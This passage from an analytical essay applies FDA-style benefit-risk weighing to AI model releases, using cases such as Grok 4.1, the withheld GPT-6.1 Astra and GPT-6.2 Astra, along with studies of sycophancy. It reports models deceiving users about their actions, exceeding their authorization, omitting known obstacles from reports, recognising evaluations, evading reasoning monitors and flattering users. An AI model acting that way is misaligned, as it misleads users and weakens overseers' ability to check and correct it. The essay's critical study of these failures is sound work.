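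$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-31/400}} \approx 54\%$$

of the time.

These preferences are surrogate endpoints, and part of the measured benefit may come from the sycophancy. xAI could have checked during the two weeks of live use whether the preferred answers were also more flattering, but it reports no measure of sycophancy from that period.

Grok 4.1 also did well on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence in which another model grades the replies to 45 role-playing scenarios. xAI followed the benchmark's rules and ran this test without a system prompt, but it ran the honesty tests with one, so it measured this gain and the losses under different conditions.

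There is less evidence that Grok 4.1 was more capable than its predecessors. xAI claimed only that the model had kept their intelligence. Grok 4.1 scored about the same as Grok 4 on most of the model card's tests of potentially dangerous knowledge and skills, but its score for finding and correcting mistakes in biology protocols was lower, at 37% compared with 47%.

The most valuable gain may have been that the non-thinking version of Grok 4.1 hallucinated less when it searched the web. But xAI compared it with Grok 4 Fast, which had a hallucination rate of 12.09% before the update, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web*. The comparison doesn't show whether Grok 4.1 made fewer errors than Grok 4, the baseline for the honesty tests.

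That missing figure could have changed the verdict. Suppose users include a wrong guess in 5% of their questions, and both models otherwise get 80% right. The thinking version's extra sycophancy would produce about 5 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If the update also cut ordinary factual errors by one percentage point, it would prevent about 10, leaving users with fewer wrong answers overall. But someone who mentions a mistaken belief about a medicine may be especially likely to act on it, so the errors may not be equally serious.

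xAI gave no reason for accepting the increases. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the greater empathy and the sycophancy may be related. When Gizmodo asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had a written rule that covered one of the two behaviours. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, under which a model could go on release if its dishonesty rate on MASK was less than 1 in 2. xAI planned to add limits based on other benchmarks. If the rule had not changed by November, Grok 4.1 passed it by one percentage point.

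It would not have passed the kind of non-inferiority test that device companies use, which requires the whole confidence interval to fall within the limit. With 1,000 questions, the interval around 49% runs from about 46% to 52%.

xAI's limit was so high that Grok could become 6 points more dishonest in a single update and still pass, although a fixed limit does prevent small losses from adding up indefinitely over many updates. The framework as quoted had no limit on sycophancy, so xAI could roughly triple Grok's sycophancy rate without breaking the rule.

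xAI had already released a model that exceeded the limit. According to the version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the framework. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was for coding, and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also noted that the model had weaker potentially dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

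This resembles how the FDA approves a drug only for a particular indication. But restricting the model to coding makes it safer only if its dishonesty matters less there. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model used through programs that can edit files and run code. A programmer who doesn't watch every step has to rely on the model's account of what it did. MASK may be a poor measure of that risk, since lying under pressure is different from misreporting a test run. Evidence of a low rate of false reports in coding tasks would have supported xAI's argument better.

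The blog's broader criticism is that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic failures the framework was meant to prevent. Even if that is true, a company could still use MASK when deciding whether an update serves its users, because the results matter to those who want a truthful assistant.

xAI later changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a modified version of MASK and a training method in which another model judges how severe a bad behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly. The company classed deception as a possible cause of catastrophic harm and sycophancy as a cause of lesser harm. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company issued under its newer name, has sections on sycophancy and on a test called "MASK-Rectified".

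An improved test can make it harder to see whether honesty is declining, because scores from different tests are not comparable. The developer can solve this by also running older models on the new test. OpenAI (2026) did this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's card.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

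On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had trouble staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done.

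The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. These accounts contain no scores, so it is unclear whether the model misreported its work in 1% of tasks or 20%, or how much worse it was than its predecessor.

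OpenAI gave up some benefits by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could handle more complex tasks with less human help, and it was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which the company calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that of every 100 obstacles an agent meets, 90 are technical problems the user wants it to solve and 10 are limits it should respect. If the agent can't tell them apart and pushes past half of each kind, it solves 45 problems and breaks 5 limits. If training makes it more persistent, so that it pushes past 80%, it solves 72 problems and breaks 8 limits. The same change produces both the gain and the harm. But if the developer can teach the agent to recognize the limits, it might solve 72 problems and break only 1. (These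 numbers are invented.)

Retraining is an attractive alternative to releasing or abandoning a model. A drug company cannot change a molecule's side effects without making a different drug, but OpenAI could keep the same underlying model and try to change how it behaved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct behaviour.

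Users could also continue to use GPT-6 Astra, which set a high standard for acting only where it had permission. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to act on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still much better than Sol. In the FDA's terms, the "current treatment option" had improved, so a fault that might once have been tolerable was now harder to justify.

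The case for waiting was also stronger because a model that exceeds its authorization can harm people who never agreed to its use. Engadget reported that OpenAI's agents had already broken into several outside systems that year, including Australia's Medicare. Users' willingness to accept the risk would not have been enough to justify release, because much of the risk fell on others.

OpenAI was under unusual pressure because of those incidents. It had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. The decision shows that OpenAI would delay a major release over these faults in September 2026, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less pressure, or if a competitor were selling a much better model.

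### The model that OpenAI released instead

OpenAI withheld only one model of the 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Astra. It published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the new model was better at complex professional projects, such as building financial models, and that its documents and spreadsheets followed users' directions more closely. OpenAI also said that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If GPT-6.2 offered most of what GPT-6.1 would have, users lost about two and a half to seven weeks of the benefit, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released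 GPT-6.1.

The new model also regressed on honesty. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the release, thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". As a hypothetical example, an agent might report that it had moved a company's records to a new system without mentioning that it could not open one of the files. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra already included tests of deception in coding and with a broken search tool.

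OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 with a known decline in the same area. These decisions could be consistent, since GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have stopped GPT-6.1 mainly because the model exceeded its authorization. OpenAI says the new models' results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, particularly on tests that resemble agents' work, which suggests it had at least partly fixed that problem. But without comparable scores for both models, outsiders cannot tell how strict OpenAI's standard was or whether it changed.

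Two other results make the new model's scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated, which weakens the evidence from before release because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on monitoring after release. thezvi argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its honesty scores.

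### Written rules that leave out the benefit

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI strengthens its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) applies this reasoning to GPT-6 Astra, which reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company concluded that it needed much stronger protection against harmful cyber actions, a conclusion that did not depend on how useful the model was.

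xAI's limit on MASK works in a similar way. Under that rule, a model with a 49% dishonesty rate could go on sale even if it offered no benefit over the old one, and a model with a 51% rate could not, even if it were far more useful. FDA reviewers instead tolerate more risk as the benefit grows, and refuse a product with no proven benefit.

Fixed limits make sense for catastrophic risks because developers can't estimate such risks well, and the benefits to users may be too small to justify even a low probability of disaster. A limit set in advance is also harder to relax, as with the FDA's change control plans.

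But most harm from sycophancy or misreported work would be smaller and more common. A model might waste a day of a programmer's work or encourage someone to stop taking a medicine. Rules meant to prevent catastrophes give little guidance on how much of this harm is acceptable in return for better code or fewer factual errors.

OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception" was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with disinformation through its terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. This dispute was mostly about people using models to mislead others. Terms of service can't stop a model from misleading its own user, because that user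 has broken no rule.

Jain's comments on GPT-6.1 Astra come closer to benefit-risk weighing. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, according to Rai. The FDA has no formula for such trade-offs either, but its reviewers give written reasons that are much more detailed than the public reasons for these four AI decisions.

| Model | Gain | Honesty problem | Mitigation | Decision | Reason given |
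|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fast, efficient coding | 71.9% dishonesty, above xAI's 50% limit | Intended for coding, not general use | Released | MASK result not a serious concern for a coding model |
| Grok 4.1 | Preferred to the previous model in 65% of comparisons | Dishonesty up from 43% to 46–49%, sycophancy from 7% to 19–23% | Training against both behaviours | Released | None for accepting the increases |
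| GPT-6.1 Astra | Harder tasks with less help, fewer left unfinished | More deception about its actions, according to press reports, and exceeding its authorization | Investigation and further training | Withheld | Did not meet OpenAI's bar on scope and reporting its work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Better professional work | More likely to omit known obstacles from its reports | More monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Released | None specific to the omissions in the quoted summary; most alignment results similar to GPT-6 Astra's |

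## A worked assessment of a more capable, less honest update

A company's release committee could use the FDA's method to give fuller reasons for its decision than xAI and OpenAI gave for theirs. For a sycophantic update, the harm is the hardest part to estimate. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure it in randomised experiments.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

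The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that took either their side or the opposite view. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply in points, with the percentage change in brackets.

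| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in different tones | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with replies credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though still clear. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it.

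In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. If we count a missing apology as a harm, the number needed to harm is 4.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers told the critical chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so a participant who came away feeling more in the right was not necessarily mistaken.

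Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and found smaller effects. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but they suggest that a committee shouldn't treat Cheng and colleagues' figures as the effect of flattery alone.

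Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They also became somewhat more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a popular chatbot would affect a great many people.

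*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy may matter less than people fear. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they leaned. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making a final choice, and others had no chat. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, and it made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

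The chatbot apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias. But this result compares the chatbot with no chatbot. A company preparing an update already has one, so a comparison between versions is more relevant. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it moved people away from their leanings less than the ordinary version did, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. An update could therefore leave users better off than they would be without AI but worse off than they were with the previous version.

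Sycophancy can also harm ordinary work. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who solved technical problems using either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Some came to rely too heavily on the more sycophantic one, and they generally did not notice that its agreement was misleading them. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken belief that the participant still held.

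### An invented update

Suppose a company compares a finished update to its chatbot with the current version on a sample of conversations that reflects typical use. The numbers in this example are invented. Of every 1,000 conversations, 700 are tasks, such as fixing code or summarising a contract, and 100 are requests for personal advice. The other 200 are casual, and the two versions handle them equally well.

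| Per 1,000 conversations | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 560 (80% of 700) | 588 (84% of 700) | +28 |
| Sycophantic endorsements | 5 (5% of 100) | 9 (9% of 100) | +4 |

A sycophantic endorsement here is a model response approving of a plan or action that a panel of experts, given the same facts, would advise against.

The committee should count endorsements as a share of all advice conversations. Cheng and colleagues leave out neutral replies and divide endorsements by the replies that clearly endorse or clearly object. Suppose that of 100 replies, 5 endorse, 45 object and 50 are neutral. Their method gives a rate of 10%. If an update turned 20 of the objections into neutral replies, the rate would rise to 17% with no extra endorsements. The committee should also report any fall in objections, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often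 took neutral replies as approval.

Human raters could check the automated counts. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people rate a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In a test, raters easily distinguished very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, mostly by the first two qualities. The agreement score would be the most useful to the committee, because a cheerful tone does little harm by itself.

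### Net benefit and the break-even weight

To compare tasks with endorsements, the committee needs a common unit. In general,

$$\text{net benefit} = \sum_i v_i B_i - \sum_j w_j H_j,$$

where each $B$ is the change in a benefit, each $H$ is the change in a harm, and $v$ and $w$ are how much one unit of each matters. If one completed task is the unit, and $w$ is the number of failed tasks that would be as bad as one sycophantic endorsement, the net benefit of this update is

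$$28 - 4w.$$

This is zero when $w = 28/4 = 7$. The update is worse than the old version if one endorsement is worse than 7 failed tasks, and better if it is less bad.

The break-even weight is useful because the committee can calculate it before agreeing on $w$. Members who would put $w$ at 2 and at 5 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both favour the update. Outsiders can also use the break-even weight to interpret a company's decision, since a company that releases this update to everyone is acting as if an endorsement were no worse than 7 failed tasks.

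Other faults can be added to the formula in the same way. Suppose the update also falsely claims to have finished 7 more tasks, and each false claim does as much harm as 2 failed tasks. The net benefit falls to $28 - 14 - 4w$, and the break-even weight falls to 3.5.

### How bad is one endorsement?

Most endorsements probably change nothing, because the user ignores the advice or would have gone ahead anyway. A few could be disastrous. The weight is an average over these outcomes, so the committee could estimate it by imagining what follows from 1,000 endorsements:

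| Outcome | Number | Harm of each, in failed tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| A needless quarrel or a small financial loss | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Serious harm, such as stopping a necessary medicine | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The total is 10,450, so the average weight is about 10, and the update fails. If serious harm followed only 1 endorsement in 1,000, the total would be about 1,450 and the weight about 1.5, so the update would pass easily. In the first estimate, nearly all of the weight comes from serious harm, which the company has probably never measured and which a test of ordinary size could miss, like PML in the natalizumab trials. The experiments cannot show how often it happens either. They measured apologies, attitudes and small financial choices, partly because researchers cannot ethically run a trial in which a chatbot encourages people to stop their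 medicine.

People also disagree about whether sycophancy is bad. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT. In about 9% of them, users raised serious concerns, for example that constant validation encourages people to cut off relationships. Other users valued the support and compared it to therapy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

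The committee could count that comfort as a benefit, but should list it separately. A model can respond warmly to someone without endorsing a bad plan, so the comfort is not a good reason to accept more such endorsements. Surveys like the FDA's for the obesity implant could help set the weight given to comfort.

### When the estimate is uncertain

The company estimated the 4 extra endorsements from a sample of about 550 advice conversations for each version, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7.

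| True increase in endorsements | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 |

If the committee sets the weight below 4, it can release the update without further testing, because the update would do net good even at the top of the range. If it sets the weight above 28, it should keep the old version, because the update would do net harm even at the bottom of the range. Between 4 and 28, the decision depends on where in the range the true value falls, which the company doesn't yet know.

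Testing four times as many conversations, about 2,200 for each version, would make the interval half as wide. If the estimate stayed at 4, the interval would run from 2.5 to 5.5, and the break-even weight from about 11 to 5. A committee that had settled on a weight of 15 could then decide, because 15 is outside that range. If it had settled on 8, which is inside the range, the result would still be uncertain, and the committee might do better to look for a way to reduce the harm.

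A larger sample would not reduce two other uncertainties. The first is whether the test tasks resemble real ones. Users are often wrong about what the problem is, as the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* were, but standard tests usually state it correctly. If the new version went along with such mistakes and so failed an extra 1% of real tasks, the gain would fall from 28 to 21 and the break-even weight to about 5.

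The second is that people may use the new version differently. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. both found that sycophancy made people more inclined to bring their problems to a chatbot. If advice conversations grew from 100 to 120 while the number of tasks stayed the same, the new version would produce 10.8 endorsements, compared with 5 from the old one. The break-even weight would again be about 5.

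### Reducing the harm

So far the committee has compared only two options, releasing the update to everyone and keeping the old version. Its other options matter more than the exact break-even weight.

It could send advice conversations to the old version and everything else to the new one. Perfect routing would keep the 28 extra tasks and avoid the 4 extra endorsements. In practice, a program has to recognise which conversations seek advice. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly sends 2% of tasks to the old version, users gain about 27 tasks and receive 0.4 extra endorsements, which raises the break-even weight to about 69.

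The conversations the program misses may be the most worrying ones. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and mentions an hour later that they plan to empty their pension fund may not look like a person seeking advice. The committee should test the program on long, mixed conversations. Until that is done, it should count the program as a further uncertainty, as the FDA does with untested precautions.

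A warning label is cheaper but less promising. To bring the harm back to the old level, it would have to make users disregard 4 of every 9 endorsements the new version gives, or 44%. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced both groups equally. A label that specifically described the model's tendency to flatter might work better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such cues could help, but did not test one. If a company expected the label to work, it could also put it on the old version.

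The committee could instead wait while engineers retrain the model. Suppose retraining takes two weeks, brings endorsements back to the old rate, and reduces the extra tasks from 28 to 26. The company expects to use the model for 26 weeks. The table compares the options over that period, for a group of users who have 1,000 conversations a week. The last three columns show the net benefit, in completed tasks, for three possible weights.

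| Option | Extra tasks | Extra endorsements | Weight 2 | Weight 10 | Weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone now | 728 | 104 | 520 | −312 | −2,392 |
| Release now with routing | 713 | 10 | 693 | 609 | 401 |
| Wait two weeks, then release the retrained version | 624 | 0 | 624 | 624 | 624 |
| Release with routing, then switch to the retrained version | 679 | 1 | 677 | 671 | 655 |

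Releasing the update to everyone is a poor choice at all three weights. It beats routing only if an endorsement is less than about a sixth as bad as a failed task, and it beats waiting only if an endorsement is less bad than a failed task. So the committee doesn't have to decide whether the weight is 5 or 15.

This conclusion depends on the mitigations working. If the program caught only half of the advice conversations, routing would allow 52 extra endorsements over the period, and its net benefit at a weight of 10 would fall from 609 to 193. If retraining had a 50% chance of failing, and the committee then had to choose again between the original update and the old version, waiting would still be better than immediate release at any weight above about 1.4. A two-week delay is short compared with 26 weeks, so the company loses little by trying. A four-month delay would be much harder to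 justify.

### How strict the evidence should be

The committee also has to decide how sure it must be before it releases anything. Drug trials are usually designed so that a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that one threshold cannot suit every disease. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, while rejecting a good one leaves them with their disease, which is much worse if they have pancreatic cancer than if they have something mild.

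The threshold calculated to minimise the expected harm from both mistakes was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly and has better treatments, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper of the same title, explain how they put numbers on the harms. They rated the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using US data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They used the same method to rate the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07. They also assumed that, before the trial, a new drug has an even chance of working, and they counted the harm from delay, because a larger trial makes patients wait longer for a good drug. The best trial for pancreatic cancer had about 1,000 patients in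 each group, compared with 2,400 for prostate cancer.

A simple rule follows from this approach. Let $c_1$ be the cost of approving a bad product, $c_2$ the cost of rejecting a good one, and $p$ the probability, after the trial, that the product is good. Approval has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_1$ and rejection has an expected cost of $p\,c_2$, so the regulator should approve if

$$p > \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

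For pancreatic cancer, this is $0.07/(0.07 + 0.71)$, or 9%. A drug that probably doesn't work would still be worth approving, because the patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer, the figure is 58%.

The release committee can use the same rule. Suppose for simplicity that the update causes either 1 or 7 extra endorsements per 1,000 conversations, and that the committee has settled on a weight of 10. If the true number is 1, the update's net benefit is 18. If it is 7, the net harm is 42. The committee should release the update to everyone only if it is at least $42/(42 + 18) = 70\%$ sure that the lower number is right. With a weight of 5, the net benefit would be 23 and the net harm 7, so the committee would need to be only 23% sure.

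How long each mistake lasts also matters. If the committee wrongly holds back a good update for two weeks of extra tests, users lose $2 \times 18 = 36$. If it wrongly releases a bad one and takes ten weeks to notice, they lose $10 \times 42 = 420$. At a weight of 10, the committee would need to be 92% sure the update is good before releasing it. If it could notice the mistake within one week, that threshold would fall to 54%.

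The method has weaknesses. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a drug either works by a fixed amount or doesn't work at all, and they use the same figure for side effects for every drug. The even starting odds are also a convenience. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's draft guidance on such methods treats the starting estimate as information from before the study, not as a subjective belief. An AI company has plenty of this information. If three of its last five updates turned out more sycophantic than its tests had indicated, it should begin with some suspicion of the sixth.

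### The completed assessment

The FDA asks companies to plan calculations like these in advance, so that they are less likely to favour the answer they want. The committee should therefore choose its weight, or at least a range, before it sees the test results. In this example it chose a weight of about 10, because it thinks serious harm could follow as many as 1 in 100 endorsements. Its version of the FDA's table might look like this.

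| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysis of condition** | Of 1,000 conversations, 700 are tasks and 100 seek personal advice. The company doesn't know how many of the people seeking advice are in crisis. | A failed task usually wastes time. A bad plan that the model endorses can injure the user or someone else. |
| **Current treatment options** | The old version completes 80% of tasks and endorses bad plans in 5% of advice conversations. The company can keep running it. | Users have a good alternative, so a short delay costs them little. |
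| **Benefit** | The update completes 28 more tasks per 1,000 conversations. The test tasks included few users with mistaken ideas. | The gain is real and useful, but may be nearer 20 in ordinary use. |
| **Risk and risk management** | The update adds 4 endorsements per 1,000 conversations (95% interval 1 to 7). Experiments show that sycophancy affects people's judgment, but not how often it leads to serious harm. Routing caught 90% of advice conversations in tests, and the company has not tried it with real users. | The increase is too large to accept for everyone. Routing should remove most of it. A warning label probably would not. |
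| **Conclusion** | The break-even weight is 7 without routing and about 69 with it. | Release the update for tasks, keep the old version for advice, and retrain. Withdraw the update if routing misses more than a quarter of advice conversations. |

Another committee could read the same evidence and decide to wait for the retrained version, particularly if it distrusted the routing.

When the company publishes its decision, it should give the harm in absolute as well as relative terms, as the FDA asks drug companies to do. "Endorsements rose by 80%" and "endorsements rose by 4 per 1,000 conversations" describe the same result, and a company could choose whichever suited it. It should also avoid counting one benefit twice, for example by listing thumbs-up ratings and return visits as separate gains when both mainly show that people liked the answers. Beyond the test results, the published reasons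 should state

- which options the committee considered, including delay, and why it rejected the others,
- how many failed tasks it treated as equal to one endorsement, and whose views it used to set that number,
- which mitigations it relied on, and whether anyone had tested them under realistic conditions,
- what result would have stopped the release, and whether the committee set that limit before testing,
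- what finding after release would make the company restore the old version, and who has the authority to order it.

Companies may be reluctant to publish the second item, because "we judged one endorsement of a bad plan to be as harmful as ten failed tasks" would look callous in a headline. But if a company does not publish the weight, its users cannot object to it.

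## Where the comparison with medicines fails

A release committee that fills in the FDA's table adopts assumptions that suit medicines. A drug has a stated use, a doctor usually stands between it and the patient, and a regulator that doesn't sell drugs decides whether to approve it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether assumptions like these hold for the most capable AI models. The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks and whether a government could run an approval system, but several of its objections also apply to a company deciding whether to release an ordinary update.

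### No fixed use

Because the FDA approves a drug for an indication, reviewers know which patients to study and what would count as a benefit. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the same person might ask it to fix code and to answer a question about a rash. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, brought together experts on the FDA and on AI to discuss this problem. In its memo, the institute argues that FDA-style review suits a finished application better than a base model, because reviewers of a base model would have to identify in advance every harm that any application might cause. The institute also points out that nobody has agreed on what it means for an AI product to be effective, so the benefit side of the benefit-risk comparison is often missing.

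An AI model is hard to define as a single product because companies that build on it can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. A complaint about a model, by contrast, may concern a version with different instructions and tools from the one its developer tested. Elias Khoury, an app developer interviewed by Sky News Arabia, asks whether a regulator would approve the first release, every major update, or every new use.

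A developer can deal with much of this by testing a fixed version of the model, with fixed instructions and tools, and judging it separately for each main use. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA similarly rates each function of a device separately. Indications also restrict a drug's use less than they seem to, since doctors may prescribe it for conditions the FDA never considered.

What the developer cannot do is give one verdict for every purpose. Suppose an update does a net good of 40 units per 1,000 coding conversations and a net harm of 60 units per 1,000 conversations about personal problems. If a share $s$ of conversations are personal, the net benefit per 1,000 is

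$$40(1-s) - 60s = 40 - 100s,$$

which is zero when $s$ is 40%. For an assistant with 10% personal conversations, the update is worth releasing. For a companionship app built on the same model, with 60%, it is harmful. The lack of an indication therefore rules out a general approval of the model, but does little damage to a weighing done use by use, provided the developer keeps checking what people use the model for.

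### No prescriber and little consent

Before taking natalizumab, a patient talks to a doctor and signs a form. People usually choose a chatbot on their own, and when a developer replaces the model behind a familiar name, they may not have chosen the new model. In April 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to the flattering version of GPT-4o within two days. Someone who did not follow the company's announcements could easily have mistaken the new praise for a fresh judgment of their ideas.

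Doctors also protect patients from the FDA's mistakes. The AI Now Institute describes physicians and insurers as a second line of defence when the agency's review has not been rigorous enough, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug they consider useless. Carpenter and Ezell add two other safeguards, the professional rules that bind prescribers and the threat of lawsuits. The equivalents for AI are still immature.

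Over-the-counter drugs, like chatbots, have no prescriber, and the FDA still regulates them. It expects people to be able to choose and use these drugs safely with only the label to guide them. Over-the-counter drugs seem the right comparison for a consumer chatbot, and they imply a stricter standard than prescription drugs do. The FDA could accept a fatal side effect of natalizumab partly because doctors would select and monitor the patients, and a chatbot's developer can't make that argument.

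Business customers are better protected because their engineers can test a new version before switching to it, and may be able to stay on the old one for a while. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies deploying someone else's model often lack the expertise, money and confidential information to test it as thoroughly as its developer could.

Developers could restore some consent by announcing the change, describing the known faults and letting people keep the old version. These steps would help a programmer, who can check a model's test reports by running the tests. They would help less with flattery, because people often fail to notice it, as the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* did. The template still works without a prescriber, but a developer should not count users' acceptance of a risk in the update's favour unless those users knew about the risk and had an alternative.

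### One fault for everyone

Doctors start patients on a new drug one at a time, and patients' bodies differ, so a rare side effect usually appears as scattered cases. But a model's users all depend on the same parameters, so if a certain kind of request makes the model delete files, it may do so for everyone who makes that request on release day.

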